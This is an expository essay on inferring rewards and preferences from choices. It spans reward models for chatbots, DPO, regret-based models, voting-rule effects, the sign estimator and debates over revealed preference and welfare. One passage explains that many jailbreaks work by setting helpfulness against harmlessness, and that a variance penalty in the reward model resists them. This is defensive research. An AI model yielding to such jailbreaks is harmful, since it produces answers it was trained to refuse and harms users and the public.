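The annotator also has no transitions to predict. She compares finished answers, so the discount factor β and her beliefs about the future usually don't enter the model. The language model writes its answer in steps, one word or part of a word at a time, but each step only adds to the text, so the transitions are certain and known.

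Direct preference optimisation can do worse than a learned reward model when transitions matter. Rawat found this by simulating a worker who accepts or rejects job offers and cares about wages and amenities, such as a short commute. The data were comparisons between 15-period careers in which every decision was random. Solving the decision problem with rewards that a neural model learned from 5,000 comparisons gave 99.9 per cent of the best possible value. Direct preference optimisation reached about 95 per cent with 500 comparisons and then stopped improving. It learned only about situations that occurred in the random careers, and it couldn't use the known transitions to work out the rest.

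A structural model with the right formula for the reward reached 99.9 per cent with 25 comparisons. One that ignored differences in amenities never exceeded 91 per cent, however many comparisons it was trained on. The results come from one small simulated problem, but they show that, with comparisons as with choice data, assuming a formula can reduce the amount of data needed but can also cause errors that more data won't fix.

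### Summed reward or regret

Before developers used comparisons to train chatbots, researchers used them to train simulated robots. An annotator watches two short clips of behaviour and says which is better. Most methods assume that her choice depends on the total reward in each clip, according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Brad Knox and colleagues questioned this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) and proposed that people judge by *regret*, or how much reward the behaviour loses compared with the best possible plan.

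Suppose a man is four steps from home and receives a reward of −1 for every step until he gets there. In one clip he takes two steps towards home, and in the other he takes two steps away. The rewards in each clip add up to −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will prefer each clip half the time. But the first clip contains no mistakes, so its regret is 0. In the second, each step has a reward of −1 and also leaves him one step further from home, so the regret is 4. With σ at 1, the regret model predicts that 98 per cent of people will prefer the first clip. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) uses a similar pair of clips and suggests that most readers would prefer the one with less regret.

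If people judge by regret and the analyst assumes summed reward, the fitted "reward" is 0 for a step towards home and −2 for a step away, although the true reward is −1 for both. The analyst has estimated Q − V, the *advantage* of each action. In the softmax model, Q − V equals σ log π(a | s), so this is the same mistake as using the logarithms of the machine owner's choice probabilities as her rewards. The fitted reward describes good behaviour in the original setting, but if the man moves house, it is still higher for steps towards the old one.

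The summed-reward model has its own identification problem. When all the clips are equally long, changing the reward for each step from −1 to 2 raises every total by the same amount, so the comparisons don't change. But with a reward of 2 per step, a man would never go home. Comparisons based on regret would distinguish the two rewards, because under the second, a step towards home would be a mistake.

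*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* found that regret fitted people's comparisons better than summed reward did, and that the choice between the two affected how well the learned rewards performed. But regret is harder to use, because calculating it requires solving for the best plan under every trial reward, as in the inner loop of Rust's algorithm. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that summed reward remains attractive because it is simpler.

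The same paper notes that the main method of fine-tuning language models can be derived from either assumption. An answer's regret is the best achievable total reward minus the answer's own total. When two finished answers respond to the same prompt, the best total is the same for both, so it cancels in the comparison, and the answer with the higher total reward also has the lower regret. The choice between the assumptions therefore matters more for clips that start in different places or stop before the task is finished.

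### Differences between people

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that all annotators have the same reward and disagree only because of taste shocks. Suppose instead that 60 per cent of people gain 2 from answer A compared with answer B, and 40 per cent lose 5. With σ at 1, the first group chooses A 88 per cent of the time and the second 0.7 per cent of the time, so A wins 53 per cent of comparisons. The reward model therefore scores A above B by log(0.531/0.469), or about 0.12, although the average gain from A is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8. If the second group lost 500 instead of 5, A would still win about 53 per cent of the time.

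The average of −0.8 makes sense only if a unit of reward means the same for everyone, which choices can't establish. Even if that were known, an analyst could not calculate the average from one comparison per person, because a population in which everyone slightly preferred A, by 0.12, would produce the same record.

Econometricians had the same difficulty with records of work and schooling. Someone who stays in a job for ten years may find it hard to leave, or she may like that kind of work more than other people do. An analyst who assumes that everyone has the same tastes will overestimate how hard it is to leave. Keane and Wolpin's 1997 model of young men's careers had four *latent types*, which differed permanently in abilities and tastes. The analyst doesn't observe anyone's type, so she averages the probability of each person's whole record over the types, as Todd and Wolpin did for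 households in Mexico.

Peter Arcidiacono and Robert Miller (2011) extended the Hotz–Miller approach to latent types. The first step then requires choice probabilities for each type, which researchers can't count directly because they don't observe anyone's type. The algorithm starts from a guess and uses each person's record to calculate the probability that she belongs to each type. It then recounts the choices for each type, weighting each person by that probability, and updates the rewards. It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing.

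All of this depends on observing the same person more than once. If each annotator compared the two answers twice, with fresh shocks each time, annotators who all had the same slight preference for A would repeat their first choice 50 per cent of the time. In the divided population, annotators would repeat it 87 per cent of the time. Someone who chose B once has an 85 per cent chance of belonging to the 40 per cent who lose from A, and someone who chose it twice has a 98 per cent chance. Three choices from each person are enough to determine each group's share of the population and how often it chooses A.

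An annotator may repeat her first answer because she remembers it, which would make people look more divided than they are. The analyst can avoid this by asking about different pairs that involve the same quality, such as bluntness, but must then assume that the quality affects each pair in a known way. A more basic problem is that developers usually pool the comparisons anonymously, which discards the information needed to find the types.

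### One reward for everyone

Siththaranjan and colleagues use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, her mood or the instructions she was given. They imagine a chatbot that helps school pupils apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay. A reward model trained on everyone's feedback would lead the chatbot to mention the grants less. This would benefit most users slightly, but the poorer ones could miss out on money they need.

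They prove that when there is hidden context, the fitted rewards rank answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of being chosen over another answer. The theorem assumes that annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, that data is unlimited, and that the network can give each answer any score.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the fitted scores rank answers in the same order as their actual average win rates. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate, so it is enough to show that each answer's predicted and actual win rates are equal. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to an answer's score is its actual average win rate minus its predicted one, and this is zero at the best fit.

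The order can depend on which other answers the annotators saw. Suppose C is a clumsy paraphrase of B. Sixty per cent of the annotators rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. They always choose according to their rankings.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
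| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

If the annotators had compared only A and B, the model would have scored A 0.41 higher than B. Adding the paraphrase puts B 0.31 ahead, because B wins every comparison with it. The model now predicts that A will beat B 42 per cent of the time, when A actually wins 60 per cent of the time. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models make this problem more likely, since they often produce the same answer in many slightly different words. The scores then depend partly on how many versions of each answer were sampled.

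Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 per cent who like A falsely report that they prefer C to B, the average win rates become 60 per cent for A, 50 for C and 40 for B, so A comes first.

How developers process the data can change the rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that many developers collect several judgements of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. A reward model fitted to these labels ranks answers by how many others they beat, which is called the *Copeland rule*. In the example, A beats both others and comes first again.

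Under either rule, an answer that everyone prefers to another will score higher if the network can give each answer any score. Rawat describes a theorem by Luise Ge and colleagues (2024) showing that this can fail when the reward is a weighted sum of features. The weights have to fit all the comparisons at once, and the best overall fit may get a unanimous judgement wrong. In Rawat's simulation with six answers and two groups of annotators, the standard method got a unanimous judgement wrong in all 30 runs once it had 2,000 comparisons of each pair. A method that Ge and colleagues designed to preserve unanimous judgements never did. But both methods ranked the same answer first, so switching methods would not have changed which answer a developer chose in this case.

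#### Estimating a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to estimate a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide distribution suggests that hidden context is affecting the judgements. They tested this on comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic, which had instructed some annotators to choose the more helpful answer and others to choose the less harmful one. The method detected the conflict without data on which instructions each annotator had followed.

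This is useful against some *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving answers it should refuse. Many work by making helpfulness conflict with harmlessness, so the answers they produce get a wide range of scores. Penalising this spread made the reward model much less likely to prefer the jailbroken answers. The penalty works here because refusing is the safer choice. In the Pell Grant example, where people disagree about useful information, the same penalty might just lead the chatbot to leave it out.

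### The sign estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, study how far the usual method departs from the average reward. They assume that rewards are weighted sums of features and that the feature differences between compared answers are normally distributed. The fitted weights are then proportional to an average of people's own weights in which each person counts according to the average variance of her choices. People with the clearest preferences therefore count least, since someone who picks one of two answers 99 per cent of the time has a variance of 0.01, compared with 0.25 for someone equally likely to pick either.

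For example, suppose answers differ in detail and in politeness. Half of the annotators give these features weights of 4 and 1, and the other half give them −2 and 1. On average, each feature has a weight of 1. But the first group is surer of its choices and so counts for less. If the differences in the two features are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the usual method gives detail about a third as much weight as politeness.

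The *sign estimator* chooses the scores that put as many pairs as possible in the order the annotators chose, ignoring how confident the predictions are. Aouad and colleagues prove that, with enough data, it ranks answers by their average reward if people's differences from the average are symmetric, meaning that a deviation in one direction is as common as an equal one in the other. Under symmetry, when two answers have the same average reward, each wins half the time. Raising one answer's average raises its chance of winning, so the majority always prefers the answer with the higher average. In the example, the deviations in the weight on detail are 3 and −3, so the sign estimator recovers equal weights.

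The method needs more data than usual. Its error shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as many comparisons. The best scores are also very hard to compute exactly, so in practice Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation.

To test the sign estimator, Aouad and colleagues simulated 200 people using profiles from long surveys of real Americans. A language model estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer each answer in 43,834 pairs. They then fitted weights to each person and treated the average as the truth. The usual method's weights pointed 63° away from this average, and the sign estimator's pointed 41° away. The usual method's rewards ranked 12 or 13 per cent of pairs differently from the average, compared with about 8 per cent for the sign estimator's.

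The sign estimator also beat a latent-type method that was told which simulated person had made each comparison. Allowing for two types improved on the usual method, but allowing for three or five made the results worse. Each annotator in the data had judged only five pairs, which gives little information about their type, so this result doesn't show that latent-type methods would do worse with more judgments per annotator.

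Symmetry didn't hold exactly in this test, so the result suggests the method can tolerate some asymmetry, but too much can make it fail. In the earlier example, 60 per cent of people gain 2 from A and 40 per cent lose 5, an average loss of 0.8. A wins 53 per cent of comparisons, so the sign estimator ranks it first, as the usual method does.

### Dropping the logistic assumption

The reward model can also use the wrong distribution for the taste shocks. Under the logistic formula, if A beats B 60 per cent of the time and B beats C 60 per cent of the time, then A must beat C 69 per cent of the time. If A actually beats C 65 per cent of the time, no set of scores will fit all three comparisons exactly, even if everyone has the same reward.

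Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, assumes only that the chance that one response is preferred to another increases with the difference in their rewards, and estimates the shape of that curve from the data. Econometricians call this a *single-index model* because the pair affects the choice only through a single number, here the difference in reward. As in direct preference optimisation, the language model's log-probabilities relative to the reference policy stand in for the reward.

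In the simplest version of the method, the developer takes a candidate policy and computes the reward difference it implies for every recorded pair. She finds the increasing curve that best converts those differences into the observed judgements, then looks for the policy with the best fit. Kallus also describes a smoother version that estimates the curve by regression. In that version, small errors in the curve affect the result only through their squares, as in the corrections for first-stage error in two-step estimation.

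When the curve is unknown, the data no longer determine the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and stretching the curve to match predicts the same judgements. Kallus avoids this problem by fixing how far the trained model may move from the reference policy. The policy with the highest reward within that limit is the same for any positive scale, so the developer doesn't need to know the scale.

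The data must still rule out uneven stretching of the reward scale, which would change the relative sizes of the reward differences. Three or more answers to the same prompt make this possible, because the difference between answers A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. The annotators must also compare a wide enough range of answers. Drawing both answers in each pair independently from the reference policy ensures that the comparisons cover the answers the policy can produce.

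Kallus's guarantees require the same curve to apply to every prompt and pair, with individual judgements varying around a common reward. The method relaxes the assumption about the shocks but still assumes that one reward describes everyone. In the divided population, A's reward is on average 0.8 lower than the other answer's, yet A wins 53 per cent of comparisons. An increasing curve that gives equally good answers an even chance can't predict a majority for the answer with the lower reward, so Kallus's method would also rank A first.

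## When an inferred reward may be read as a preference

Economists and developers of language models both call the rewards they infer "preferences", but the word can stand for three claims. Suppose an analyst infers from the machine owner's record that running a worn machine costs her 2.20. By calling this a preference, he may mean only that a model containing this number reproduces her choices. He may mean that she dislikes running a worn machine, and by that much compared with her other costs. Or he may mean that she would be better off if somebody removed the cost.

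The first claim requires the model to fit the record, and to predict well if the analyst wants forecasts. The second also requires the right anchor, discount factor and account of her beliefs and mistakes, because a wrong assumption about any of these gives a different reward that fits equally well. She must also have a fairly stable attitude for the number to measure. The third claim also requires that getting what she wants is good for her. She may replace worn machines because they endanger the man who operates them, in which case she wants the replacement but he gets most of the benefit.

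### Preference as a summary of choice

Some researchers accept only the first claim and treat a reward as a device for prediction. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that we can predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that he knows the mathematics of colliding balls, although he doesn't. Ng and Russell, in a passage that Rawat and Rust quote, gave a similar justification for inferring rewards, which is that a reward often describes behaviour much more compactly than a policy does. Rust's two cost parameters, for example, take the place of 90 separate replacement probabilities. Rawat describes reinforcement learning as a "control culture", whose task is to act in the world rather than to understand it, and the builder of a helicopter autopilot needs a reward only for that purpose. But someone who treats a reward only as a tool for prediction or control has no grounds for saying that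 a subsidy on engines is good for the people who buy them.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer also start from choice, but they derive welfare from it. In their essay *The Case for Mindless Economics*, first circulated in 2005, saying that someone prefers A to B means that she would choose A over B. They accept that psychology and neuroscience can be useful to economists, as Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) notes, but they deny that brain scans can refute an economic model, because the model contains no claims about brains. Their slides for a talk, *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, use risk aversion as an example. To a neuroscientist it may be a fear response in the amygdala, while to an economist it is a property of a utility function that represents choices among gambles.

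Gul and Pesendorfer treat welfare in the same way. According to the slides, the economist's notion of welfare is "a definition, not a theory", so evidence can't disprove it and a critic can only offer another definition. They criticize, among others, a paper on addiction by Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi, who argued that if smokers' plans are inconsistent over time, we can no longer assume that smokers act in their own best interests. Gul and Pesendorfer answer that such critics have no worked-out definition to replace the economist's.

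Gul and Pesendorfer's best argument concerns a model by Kőszegi and Rabin in which people dislike losses relative to what they expected. In this model, a person may choose an option if, when she expects it, she doesn't prefer to switch to another. Gul and Pesendorfer show that the model allows exactly the same choices as one in which a person can compare any two options but her preferences may form a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Choices alone therefore can't show whether feelings of loss are responsible. Gul and Pesendorfer conclude that the feelings add nothing to the economic content of the theory. Someone who cares about the feelings could equally conclude that economists need evidence besides choices.

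A definition can fail to answer the question people are asking, even though it can't be false. A health minister who wants to know whether a cigarette tax would help smokers learns little if "help" just means "give them what they would choose". To define the owner's preference by choice, Gul and Pesendorfer would also have to include choices she has never faced. The three tables of costs from the earlier sections fit her record equally well, and they describe different preferences only because she would choose differently on the machine's last day.

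### Preference as a judgement

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that we can't even tell whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. In one of his examples, a dinner guest politely declines the last apple in the basket but takes one if there are two. An analyst who records the options as "this apple" and "nothing" sees her reverse her choice when a second apple appears, which violates a standard condition for rational choice. The reversal disappears if the analyst describes the first option as "taking the last apple", but he would think of doing so only if he knew something about manners.

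The same problem arises whenever an analyst decides what to include in the state. An analyst who omits the number of apples left and uses the softmax formula will treat the guest's manners as a taste shock.

Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, goes further and defends the view that a preference is a person's own comparison of two options, taking into account everything that matters to her. On this view, choice depends on both preference and belief. In Hausman's example, Romeo chooses death because he believes Juliet is dead, and it would be absurd to infer that he prefers death to a life with her. Likewise, the choices of the machine owner who hasn't noticed that her machines now last longer reflect her mistaken belief as well as her preferences.

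Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, names two common arguments against equating preferences with patterns of choice. The first is that choices also depend on beliefs, as Romeo's did. The second is that preferences are supposed to cause choices. If a buyer's preference for new machines is just the fact that she buys them, it can't also explain why she buys them. People also have preferences about things they can't choose, such as preferring spring to winter.

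A defender of revealed preference can reply that choices show beliefs too, but this requires a prize to be worth the same to a person whatever happens. On that assumption, Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if her choices among bets satisfy certain axioms, we can represent them with one set of probabilities and one utility function. But an umbrella is worth more to her in rain than in sunshine, and an analyst who assumed it was worth the same in both would mistake her wish to stay dry for a belief that it will rain.

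In *What Preferences Really Are*, Angner (2018) rejects Hausman's definition for a different reason, arguing that economists don't need an explicit definition of preference. Hausman replies that it is important to clarify the concept rather than leave it to formal conditions and to whatever economists do when they explain and predict. Hausman's case is stronger when the analyst is assessing welfare than when predicting choices, because whether we ought to satisfy a preference depends on what a preference is.

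On Hausman's definition, a preference is a total comparison of the alternatives, so the inferred reward r(s, a) is only part of one. When the owner compares keeping with replacing this month, she also considers the future and whatever causes the taste shocks, such as a discount or a rude salesman. Her preference therefore corresponds to the difference in Q(s, a) + ε(a) between the two actions.

Hausman regards preferences as evidence of what is good for people when they are well informed, good at judging their own interests and choosing with those interests in mind. He does not think that satisfying a preference automatically makes someone better off, since a person may want something for another's sake or because she is misinformed. The owner probably meets these conditions when she buys a machine, but a patient choosing between two drugs she has never heard of may not.

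### Welfare when choices conflict

Behavioural economists have found many cases in which people's choices change for reasons that seem irrelevant. Douglas Bernheim's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016) asks how to make coherent statements about welfare when choices are inconsistent for reasons we don't fully understand. It lists several existing approaches, including classifying some choices as mistakes and asking people how happy they are.

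Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to rank options directly from choices, without a utility function. In their main criterion, A is better than B if the person never chooses B when A is available, whatever the circumstances. Suppose a dealer offers the machine owner three service contracts. She chooses whichever of A and B is listed first on the form, but never chooses C when either is available. By this criterion, A and B are both better than C, but neither is ranked above the other. The dealer could stop offering C without making her worse off, and nobody has to decide which order reveals her true preference.

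The criterion may leave too many pairs unranked. Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, tested two such "model-free" approaches on standard laboratory and field data and found that they usually left little ambiguity about what a person should get from each set of options.

The result doesn't carry over to the softmax model, in which every action has a positive probability. The owner replaces one good machine in ten, so the criterion can't rank either keeping or replacing a good machine above the other. Applied to a long enough record, it would rank nothing. The analyst could treat each month's taste shocks as part of the circumstances, but he can't see them. He could also set aside the months in which the owner made a mistake, but he would have to decide what counts as one. Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to exclude choices, for example when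 there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options.

Kőszegi and Rabin argue that some assumption about mistakes is unavoidable. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads three times, and a man would rather win $9 if the next toss is tails than $10 if it is heads. If we assume that he wants more money however the coin lands, his choice shows that he wrongly thinks tails is more likely. We could instead assume that his beliefs are correct and that he enjoys money more if the coin lands tails. His choice fits both accounts, but we would correct him only if we accepted the first.

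Kőszegi and Rabin also point out that a person's choice from a set of options doesn't show how good it is for her to have that set. A woman who orders fruit from a menu that includes cake may spend the meal wishing she had ordered the cake, and she may be happier at a restaurant that serves only fruit. She orders fruit at both restaurants, so her orders don't reveal this difference. Economists usually assume that her well-being depends only on what she eats, but Kőszegi and Rabin note that this is a psychological assumption that choices can't confirm. They suggest using reports of happiness as well as choices.

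#### The inner rational agent

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) object to the practice of correcting for people's mistakes to find what they really want. They say it treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. The economist then tries to reconstruct what the inner agent would choose if the shell didn't interfere, but Infante and his coauthors see no psychological evidence that such an agent exists.

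Their argument uses the example of a cafeteria customer who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front. Even with complete information, unlimited powers of reasoning and perfect self-control, he may still feel more like eating cake when it is in front of him. He hasn't made an error of logic, and he can't work out by reasoning which display leads him to choose what he truly prefers, so there may be no preference for the economist to recover.

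Hausman replied in the same year that correcting mistakes doesn't require an inner agent. If the machine owner orders the wrong model because she misread the catalogue, we can say she made a mistake without supposing there is a perfect chooser inside her. This reply works well for errors of fact, which the person would acknowledge once someone pointed them out. It works less well for the cake example, where an analyst who reports a single underlying reward has probably invented it.

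### What a second option is worth

Taste shocks and mistakes can explain the same choices, but they have different implications for welfare.

Suppose there is one café near the machine owner's workshop, and lunch there has a systematic reward of v. A second café opens whose lunch has the same systematic reward. If her choices vary because of independent taste shocks, the log-sum gives her expected reward:

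σ log[ exp(v/σ) + exp(v/σ) ] = v + σ log 2

She gains σ log 2, or about 0.69σ, because she can now go to the second café on days when she prefers it. If her choices vary because she picks carelessly, she still gets v wherever she eats, so the new café adds nothing. Either way, she divides her lunches evenly between the two, so her choices don't show which explanation is true.

In a dynamic model, it can matter a lot whether choices vary because of taste shocks or mistakes. In an earlier example, a second dealer began selling the same replacement machine at the same price. In the taste-shock model, this raises the value of having a good machine from −13.43 to −10.85. The gain of about 2.6 equals 71 per cent of the cost of a replacement, although the owner can buy nothing that she couldn't buy before. If her choices vary because of mistakes, the second dealer doesn't change the value of her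 best plan.

Whether a rule helps or harms her can depend on which explanation is right. Suppose she has a good machine, which she would replace 10 per cent of the time, and a regulator forbids her to replace it this month. Apart from the shocks, keeping is worth 2.20 more than replacing. If she replaces good machines only when she has a special reason, the rule makes her worse off by an average of log(1/0.9), or 0.11. If those replacements are mistakes, it makes her better off by an average of 0.1 × 2.20, or 0.22, measured by the values she uses when planning.

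Developers face the same question when deciding whether a chatbot should offer two drafts of an email instead of one. According to Halpern and colleagues, the usual training method assumes that conflicting judgements are just noise around one common truth. If so, a second draft with the same score adds nothing, but it is worth offering if people disagree because they want different emails.

Choices made in advance can help to distinguish taste shocks from careless choice. In 1979 David Kreps modelled people who choose between menus before choosing from them, and Gul and Pesendorfer cite his paper as an example of how to study psychology through choice. Someone who may win a lottery would want to buy an expensive car if she won and nothing if she didn't, so she prefers a menu with both options to a menu with only one. Similarly, an owner who expects taste shocks should be willing to give up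 as much as 0.69σ to keep the second café open, while one who knows that she picks carelessly between equally good lunches would give up nothing.

The test works only if the person can foresee what will make her choices vary, and she may not realise how careless she is. The test may also fail if she fears temptation and pays to have an option removed, a case that Gul and Pesendorfer themselves modelled in 2001.

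### Putting rewards into money

A gain of 0.69σ means little to anyone deciding whether to pay for a second option. If the record includes prices, the analyst can convert rewards into money. Suppose the systematic reward of a hotel room is

v = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … − αp

where the x's are features of the room, p is its price, and α is the amount of reward lost for each unit of money spent. If the analyst adds one unit of the first feature and raises the price by θ₁/α, v stays the same. The ratio θ₁/α is therefore the guest's *willingness to pay* for that feature. The ratio doesn't depend on σ, because changing σ rescales both coefficients equally. If a harbour view adds 0.6 to the reward and every HK$100 on the price subtracts 0.2, the view is worth HK$300.

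Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, applied this method to language models acting as travel assistants. They took the room features from a study of guests at a Hong Kong hotel: the view, the floor, access to the hotel club, the minibar, a guest smartphone, the cancellation terms, and a price between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night. They randomly paired the 480 possible rooms to make 240 choices. They told each model that a user relied on it to decide, and fitted a logit formula to its answers.

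The method gave meaningful estimates of willingness to pay for three larger models, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and these were generally higher than those of the human guests. It failed for the smaller models tested. They tended to pick whichever room came first, the logit formula explained little of their behaviour, and the price coefficient sometimes had the wrong sign, as if they preferred to pay more. The ratio θ₁/α can still be calculated when α is negative, but it should not be interpreted as a willingness to pay.

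Even the sensible amounts are hard to read as the models' own preferences. The amounts rose when the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying, or included examples of the user choosing expensive rooms, and fell when the user was a student on a budget. We would expect this pattern from an assistant estimating what somebody else wants, as the models were prompted to do.

The price coefficient also makes the doubtful parts of a model easier to see. With the invented figures above, a second room identical to the first would be worth (log 2)/0.002, or about HK$347, which is more than the view. An analyst who saw that figure would probably reconsider whether the shocks for the two rooms were independent. Measuring rewards in money doesn't make them comparable between people, though, because a rich guest may pay HK$300 for a view she hardly cares about.

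Reward models usually have no price coefficient. Annotators give up nothing to get a better answer, so its score can't show whether the improvement is worth a longer wait or a higher subscription fee. The score also doesn't show how strongly anyone feels. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the usual method tends to favour widely acceptable answers over ones that some people love and others hate. A developer could get part of the missing information by asking people to choose between a good answer now and a better one in a minute. Their choices would measure the improvement's value in minutes of waiting, at least for people who were actually waiting for the answer.

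### Clicks and mental states

Recommendation systems infer what people want from what they click, watch and scroll past. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan argue that such systems should try to infer the mental state behind an action instead of only predicting the action. They call this the *inversion problem*. Someone may watch a video because she values it, or because it started playing and she didn't stop it, and a program doesn't need to distinguish these reasons to predict that she will watch.

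Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan modeled what happens when a platform treats the reward it infers from a user's choices as her preference. In their model, the user continues on impulse whenever the next item is tempting. When nothing tempts her, she looks ahead to decide whether to continue, as she does when deciding whether to open the app.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, each item takes time that the user could have spent on something worth 1. The first item is worth 3 to her and the later ones are worth nothing. After each item, the next one is tempting with probability p, and she stops as soon as it isn't. On average she watches p/(1 − p) extra items, so opening the app is worth 3 − 1 − p/(1 − p).

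| Chance that the next item is tempting | Items watched per visit | Value of a visit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 4 | −1 |

As the items become more tempting, she watches more and gets less out of it. A platform that measures success by viewing time would keep raising p. Once p passes two thirds, a visit leaves her worse off than not visiting, and a user who foresees this stops opening the app. Viewing then drops from about three items per visit to none. So a user who never comes back may have left because the content was dull or because it was too hard to stop watching, and these call for opposite responses from the platform.

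An analyst who fitted a reward to every decision to watch another item would conclude that the user values every item she watches. Better evidence comes from decisions she makes when nothing is tempting her, such as whether to open the app tomorrow or delete it. Relying on those decisions gives more weight to the part of her that plans. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden could object that this planner is just another inner rational agent, and that an evening of aimless watching may be what she wants. The objection has less force if she complains about the lost evenings or pays for software that blocks the app.

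### Preferences as a target for alignment

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton object more broadly to the idea that AI systems should be built to satisfy human preferences. They say this idea rests on treating people as approximate maximisers of a utility function.

Some researchers argue that a utility function leaves out much of what people value, because some values can't be traded off on one scale. Suppose a student can't decide between training as a doctor and training as a musician. A softmax model with equal rewards predicts that she will choose each with probability one half, and that a medical scholarship worth 2.20σ to her would raise the probability of medicine to 90 per cent. But if she can't compare the two lives, she may be just as undecided after the offer. An analyst using the model would then conclude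 that she doesn't care about money.

Scores also leave out the reasons for a choice. An annotator may choose an answer because it is honest, tactful or funny, but the reward model receives only the choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards that suit their role, rather than people's preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. For example, a pupil might prefer to have a tutoring program write her essay, but a good tutor wouldn't do it.

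One reply is that the critique applies only to a narrow kind of preference. Preferences in Hausman's sense are comparisons that take in everything that matters to a person, including her duties and her view of what a tutor should do. The pupil may want the essay written tonight and still think, all things considered, that the program should refuse. This reply defends the concept of preference, but the broader a preference is, the less likely quick comparisons between two answers are to measure it.

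Another reply is that people also disagree about standards, so somebody still has to combine their views. Halpern and colleagues describe alignment as finding fair principles for including people's different values. Negotiation and voting are two ways of doing this. Arguing about standards may be more useful than arguing about individual answers, but it doesn't remove the disagreement.

When Anthropic asked some annotators to judge which of two answers was more harmful, the annotators were applying a standard, not reporting what they liked. A reward model trained on their choices estimates how they interpret "harmful". Calling the inferred reward a preference is misleading, although it may be a better guide for a chatbot than the annotators' preferences would be.

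### Tests before claiming a preference

An analyst can first test an inferred reward without new data by estimating it again under every anchor, discount factor and explanation of randomness that she can't rule out, and keeping only the conclusions that hold in all of them. If the replacement cost is known from invoices, the machine owner's worn machine costs 2.20 more to run than a good one, whatever the owner's discount factor. The cost of running a good machine varies between 0 and 1.45, so the analyst shouldn't report a single figure for it.

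She can then predict what people will do in circumstances where the remaining explanations imply different choices, and write down the prediction before seeing what people choose. For example, if 20 owners each had a worn machine on its last day, the true costs would imply about 4 replacements, while the assumption that keeping a machine is free would imply about 13.

A researcher can test whether an inferred reward includes a mistaken belief by telling people the facts and seeing whether their choices change. She can test whether there is a stable preference at all by changing things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options, as Reusens and colleagues did with language models. If the choices follow the order, she has measured the effect of how the options were presented rather than a preference.

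Offering the same choice twice helps to distinguish taste shocks from mistakes. A researcher can also ask people about the choices that look wrong, as Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) did in a laboratory. They asked participants whether they wanted their choices to follow certain rules of rational choice, then showed them where their choices had broken those rules. Participants changed their choices more often than they gave up the rule, which is some evidence that they regarded the choices as mistakes, though some may only have wanted to look consistent.

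To make a claim about welfare, the analyst also needs evidence from after the choice. She can ask whether people who lived with the result would choose it again, whether they pay to keep the option or to have it removed, and how satisfied they are. Each answer can mislead, because people get used to bad outcomes and defend decisions they can't undo. Developers of reward models could start by asking people who acted on a chatbot's medical advice whether it helped, then comparing their answers with the scores given by annotators who had only read the advice.
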